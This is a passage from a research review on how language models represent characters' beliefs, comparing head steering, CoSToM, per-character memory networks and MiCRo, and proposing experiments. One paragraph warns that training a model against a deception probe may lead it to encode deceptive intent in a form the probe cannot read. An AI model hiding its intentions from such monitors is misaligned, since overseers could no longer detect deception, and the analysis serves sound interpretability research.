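The findings suggest four changes to a model: strengthening information that it contains but doesn't use, giving it a separate memory for each character, adding a module for social reasoning, and changing its training. Researchers have tried versions of all four, and some of the models improved. None of these experiments shows that a model improved because its designers knew how it represents beliefs.

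### Strengthening the heads that a question needs

If a model already has the right information, it may be enough to give that information more influence on the answer. Wang and colleagues tried this with Pythia, in which they had found some attention heads that favour a known fact and others that favour a belief stated in the prompt. Their system, Mechanist, trains a probe to sort prompts into three kinds: plain questions about the world, questions about reality that follow someone's false belief, and questions about what that person thinks. While the model runs, Mechanist multiplies the output of the matching heads by

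α = 1 + p · (α_max − 1)

p is the probability that the probe assigns to that kind of question, and α_max is the largest factor allowed. If p is 0.9 and α_max is 3 (an invented value), the heads' output becomes 2.8 times as large. If the probe assigns a probability above 50% to a plain question about the world, Mechanist changes nothing. Pythia's own parameters stay the same.

The test had 2,569 questions about facts that the probe had not seen in training. For comparison, Wang and colleagues added a hint to the prompt that told the model whether to answer with the fact or with the person's belief.

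| Model | Gain from the hint (points) | Gain from strengthening heads (points) | Correct answers that became wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | 15.3 | 1.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 3.1 | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.1 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

The hint is a weak baseline because the Pythia models had no instruction tuning. A simple text search could also replace the probe, since questions about reality in the published templates start with "In reality" and questions about beliefs use the word "thinks".

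The gain was largest in Pythia-410M, the only one of the three models in which Mechanist could not clearly locate the heads. That model had the most room to improve, since its reports of stated beliefs were correct only 46% of the time. But the result also makes it less clear that the choice of heads matters. Wang and colleagues compared switching off their heads with switching off random ones, but they report no such comparison for strengthening heads.

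Sorting the questions first avoids a problem with ordinary steering. Kwon's recognition vector, for example, did not work for people who wanted criticism. A system that first predicts what each person wants could choose a vector to match.

In the example of Noor's milk, though, the right answer depends both on whether the question is about her belief and on whether she saw the swap. A probe that determined whether she saw it would be doing the part of the task that requires theory of mind.

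### From inferring a wish to acting on it

In a negotiation over camping supplies, a model may correctly answer that its partner wants firewood and then offer water. Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, tried to close this gap with two copies of the same model. The first copy reads the dialogue. The researchers take its activations at one layer and insert them into the second copy, which has to say what each speaker believes, wants and intends. The loss is

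L = −log P(y′ | h, q)

where h stands for the inserted activations, q is the question and y′ is the right answer. The second copy stays frozen, and training adjusts only the layers of the first copy up to the one where the activations come from. It does so through LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a model's fixed weights. After training, the second copy receives the same kind of activations with a different instruction, to write the next reply.

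Human experts scored replies to 100 negotiation dialogues from 0 to 1 on how well they reflected the partner's mental state, how coherent they were and how effective they were as negotiation:

| Method | Llama-3-8B: mental state | Coherence | Strategy | Qwen2.5-7B: mental state | Coherence | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Model writes down the partner's mental state first | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
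| The same, with fine-tuning | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Adapters in all layers of the second copy too | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| CoSToM | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Human raters scored CoSToM highest throughout. With Llama, its lead over the version with more adapters was 0.18 for mental states but only 0.04 for strategy. GPT-5.1 also rated the replies, and it scored CoSToM slightly below that version on Llama's coherence and strategy. The method needs labelled dialogues for training, access to the model's weights, and about twice the memory of a single model.

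The gains are clearer than the explanation for them. Li and colleagues trained early layers because the second copy answered best with activations from those layers. For Llama, the copy's accuracy on one speaker's desires was 37% with activations from the first layer they tested, 41% two layers later and 2% near the last layer. They conclude that models represent mental states mainly in early layers.

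Probes on Noor's story point to the middle layers instead, probably because the method is different. A linear probe can read only what the model has already computed. The second copy in CoSToM is a full language model, so it can compute the answer itself from activations that still contain the words of the dialogue, as early activations do. Late activations may fail because they are in a form that the second copy can't use. A version of CoSToM with adapters only in later layers would help show whether the early layers matter.

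### A memory for each character

False-belief stories require a reader to keep several versions of the facts, so an obvious design is to store each version separately. Researchers tried this before today's language models existed. Their starting point was the memory network, which stores each sentence of a story as a vector and searches these vectors several times:

uₖ₊₁ = uₖ + oₖ

Here uₖ is the vector for the question after k searches, and oₖ combines the stored sentences, with more weight on those that best match uₖ. Adding the two lets the next search build on what the last one found.

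Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths reported in 2017 that such a network failed a false-belief test. They then gave it one memory for each character and one for an observer. Each character's memory received only sentences about events the character was present for, and the network learned which memory to consult.

Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, gave both designs harder tests. In one story, Sally leaves the kitchen and Anne moves the milk from the fridge to the pantry. The questions ask where Sally will look, where Anne thinks Sally will look, where the milk is now and where it was at the beginning. In the harder version, each test story joined four such episodes. The last column gives accuracy on where Sally will look when she has missed the move:

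| Network | All questions (%) | With irrelevant sentences added (%) | Sally's false belief (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared memory | 82.4 | 77.0 | 17.3 |
| One memory per character | 91.1 | 87.4 | 56.4 |
| Entity network | 93.7 | 88.6 | over 95 |
| Relation network | 94.3 | 76.8 | over 95 |

Giving the network a separate memory for each character tripled its accuracy on Sally's false belief and made it the least sensitive to irrelevant sentences. But the entity network, which has no such memories, did better. It updates a set of slots as it reads and learns what to keep in them. It passed every type of belief question and failed only the question about where the milk had been at the beginning, which it answered correctly about 75% of the time. The relation network's high score on false beliefs is less impressive, because it was right only 71% of the time about where Sally would look when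 she had seen the move.

Much of the difficulty was finding the right episode. In another comparison, reducing the shared memory from 50 sentences to 10 raised accuracy on Sally's false belief from 5.1% to 97.5%. The smaller memory could hold at most two episodes, so the network had fewer to choose from.

The design with separate memories also gets help with the hardest step, which is deciding which sentences go into Sally's memory. That decision already settles what she knows. A separate memory gives a model a place to store Sally's belief but no way to work out what it is. The lookback account is also weakest at this step.

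Later systems applied the idea in other settings. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) describes a network that watches a simulated agent, stores its past movements and retrieves the relevant ones to predict what it will do next. The paper presents this memory as crucial for a demanding false-belief test. That year, Sclar, Kumar and colleagues also introduced SymbolicToM, which can be added to an existing language model and tracks several characters' beliefs outside it. Li and colleagues object that such external aids give little insight into what the model itself represents, and little control over it.

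Ackerman's list of what each player knew served as an external memory, and models that reason in writing now have such a memory of their own.

The internal evidence gives less support for building separate stores into the network itself. In the models that Steele and colleagues studied, real and believed colours shared storage, and a separate mechanism selected between them. A designer following that result would improve the selection mechanism without changing the storage.

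### One module for social reasoning?

If social reasoning used its own parts of a model, designers could build those parts in deliberately. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* with a design called MiCRo. They started from small pretrained models and made four copies of every layer, called experts, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Each expert corresponds to a network in the human brain, and the social expert corresponds to the theory-of-mind network.

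At each layer, a small network called a router sends each token to one expert. The model therefore does about as much computation per token as the original, although it stores roughly four times as many layer parameters. The same token can go to the social expert in one layer and the logic expert in the next.

Training had three stages:

1. OpenAI's o1 wrote step-by-step answers to questions from 19 reasoning datasets, and GPT-4o assigned each sentence to one of the experts. The researchers trained each expert on its own sentences, using 3,055 examples in total.
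2. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary instruction examples and let the router choose the experts.

The experts largely kept their roles from the first stage through the much longer third stage. On 1,000 short sentences, the router's preference for the social expert correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much each sentence concerned mental states. Removing the logic expert from the versions based on Llama-3.2 sharply lowered their mathematics scores, while removing the social expert raised them slightly. Removing the language expert lowered scores on every benchmark.

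AlKhamissi and colleagues compared MiCRo with two baselines trained on the same data, an undivided model and a four-expert model without assigned roles. MiCRo matched or beat comparable four-expert models on mathematics, academic knowledge and mixed reasoning. The advantage was significant for the one-billion-parameter version, but only on some benchmarks for the three-billion-parameter version. The clearer benefit is that users can control the model by switching off an expert or leaving only one running.

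The study provides much less evidence about theory of mind. None of its four main benchmarks tests false beliefs or implied meaning, so a rise in mathematics scores without the social expert doesn't show what that expert contributes. The theory-of-mind localizer also picked out the social expert's units poorly, although it did better in the larger model. The researchers suggest that its ten pairs of stories were too few. The router sends social sentences to the social expert partly because it was trained on GPT-4o's labels, so this pattern can't show that social reasoning is naturally separate.

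Many large models already contain experts, but their designers don't assign the experts subjects. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports a pre-registered test of one such model, Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and 128 experts. Most of the experts' apparent specialisation disappeared under causal tests. An expert that often processes one kind of text may therefore not be necessary for processing it.

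Experiments on shared mechanisms give a stronger reason to doubt the value of a dedicated social module. Both the transfer from Python code to Alice's belief and the box task in *On Emergent Social World Models* suggest that reasoning about beliefs depends on a general ability to keep track of people, objects and states. A social module would have to learn this ability again or depend on other modules for it. Improving how a model connects people, objects and states could help with both belief and box tasks.

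Researchers could test that idea without changing the architecture. They would train one copy of a model on examples involving boxes, photographs and Python lists, a second on belief stories and a third on unrelated text, with the same amount of training for each. If poor bookkeeping causes the model's mistakes about beliefs, the first copy should improve on Noor's story without having seen any like it. If only the second copy improves, the model more likely has trouble working out what a character knows.

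Han and colleagues provide the best evidence for some separation, but their social tasks hardly tested beliefs. The evidence so far would fit a model with some specialised knowledge of people and a general system for keeping track of who knows what.

### Training on more varied stories

Bortoletto and colleagues describe contrastive activation addition as a way to remedy brittle representations of belief after training. They also suggest comparing kinds of fine-tuning, such as human feedback and synthetic data, and looking for ways to build perspective-taking circuits into models. They did not test either idea.

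Their results, and others on how models fail, indicate what new training stories should vary:

- Irrelevant text should appear between the events and the question, without changing the answer.
- Characters should miss events in many ways, such as turning away, leaving the room or misreading a sign, so that the word "not" is no longer a reliable cue.
- Each story should have a version in which the character notices the change, so that the model gains nothing by always naming the original state.
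- Some stories should involve removing an object, which CodeLlama handled badly.

Nematzadeh and colleagues trained the older networks on stories without irrelevant sentences, and accuracy on the harder stories fell by 4 to 17 points when such sentences appeared in the test. A simple next step would be to include irrelevant sentences in the training stories. If accuracy then fell only when the test used other kinds of irrelevant sentence, the model would have learned to ignore the kinds it was trained on without becoming more robust in general.

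A more direct method adds a second goal to training:

L = L_text + λ · L_belief

L_text is the usual loss for predicting text, L_belief is the loss of a probe that predicts a character's belief from the activations, and λ sets the weight of L_belief. CoSToM's training loss is similar but uses a frozen language model in place of the probe.

### How training can spoil a probe

A probe's accuracy is informative because nothing in the model's training aimed at making the probe succeed. An added belief loss removes that condition. For the simple linear probe p = σ(w · x + b), the slope of the loss with respect to the activations x is

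∂L_belief / ∂x = (p − y) · w

where y is 1 if the statement is true for the character and 0 if it is false. The loss therefore rewards movement along the probe's own direction w. Suppose that later layers take the answer from a different direction, perpendicular to w. The model can then reduce the loss by writing the label along w, where the rest of the network ignores it. Probe accuracy might rise from 70% to 99% while the accuracy of the answers went from 65% to 66% (the numbers are invented).

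To get the label right in new stories, the model must either work out the belief or use a cue such as "not". A high score after training doesn't show which of these the model did, or whether it uses the result.

Training a new linear probe afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the probe would find the same label. Researchers would need stories with unfamiliar wording, tests of the effects of patching the representation, and tasks that require a model to act on a belief without being asked about it.

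The risk is greater when training penalises a probe's detections. If a company trains a model until a probe no longer finds any intention to deceive, the model may have lost the intention, or it may now encode it in a form that the probe can't read, such as two separate facts that only later layers combine. The company couldn't use the probe to tell which had happened.

After CoSToM's training, accuracy on one speaker's desires at layer 24 of Llama rose from 2.4% to 51.5%, and accuracy on a persuader's desires at layer 2 rose from 51.0% to 99.2%. Li and colleagues describe this as rescuing and amplifying the model's representations. But the frozen copy used to measure the improvement also supplied the training objective. The scores come from new dialogues, so the training did generalise. The human ratings of the replies are better evidence that it was useful, because the training did not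 optimise for them directly.

### Which designs come from looking inside models?

A finding guides a model's design only if it determines a choice, such as which attention heads to strengthen or which layers to train. A design can agree with a finding that had no influence on it. Even when a finding does determine a choice, it is useful only if other choices would have worked less well.

| Design | Where the idea came from | Comparison still needed |
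|---|---|---|
| Mechanist's strengthened heads | Heads found in the same family of models | Strengthening random heads |
| CoSToM | Layers from which a second copy could answer | Adapters in later layers only |
| One memory per character | False-belief tests for children | Memories that receive random sentences |
| MiCRo | Networks in the human brain | The same experts, tested on false beliefs and implied meaning |

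Only Mechanist and CoSToM used measurements from inside the models they changed. The other two designs might still be good, but their success would be weak evidence for any account of how ordinary language models represent beliefs, since researchers could have built both designs without training a probe.

### Testing whether a probe can improve an architecture

Suppose probes can read Noor's belief well at layer 15, but poorly at layer 25 when irrelevant text follows the story. This would suggest that the model infers her belief and then loses it. A designer could add a small attention component that lets later layers retrieve activations directly from layer 15.

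To find out whether the probe result was useful, researchers would train five versions of the model on the same stories, with several random starting points for each:

| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| No new component | Whether the extra training is enough |
| Adapters with as many parameters as the component | Whether any added capacity would help |
| Component that retrieves from layer 15 | Whether the design works |
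| Component that retrieves from a randomly chosen layer | Whether the probe's choice of layer matters |
| Component whose layer comes from trying many and keeping the best | Whether ordinary trial and error does as well |

None of the model versions should be trained with a belief loss, so that probes remain usable as a measure. The main score would be the share of story pairs for which a model answers both the true-belief and the false-belief story correctly, with new wordings and irrelevant text. With about 1,250 story pairs per model version, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers should also ask the models what is really in the pitcher, include tests with false labels and outdated photographs, and check that general abilities have not declined.

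If the third version beats the first, second and fourth, the probe has identified a useful place to change the network. If the fifth version does as well as the third, the probe may still have made it unnecessary to try every layer. The last check is to patch the new component's output with its output from the story in which Noor sees the swap. The model's answer about Noor's belief should change from "oat" to "almond", while its answer about the pitcher should stay the same. If the patch doesn't have this effect, the component improved the scores for some reason other than carrying Noor's belief.
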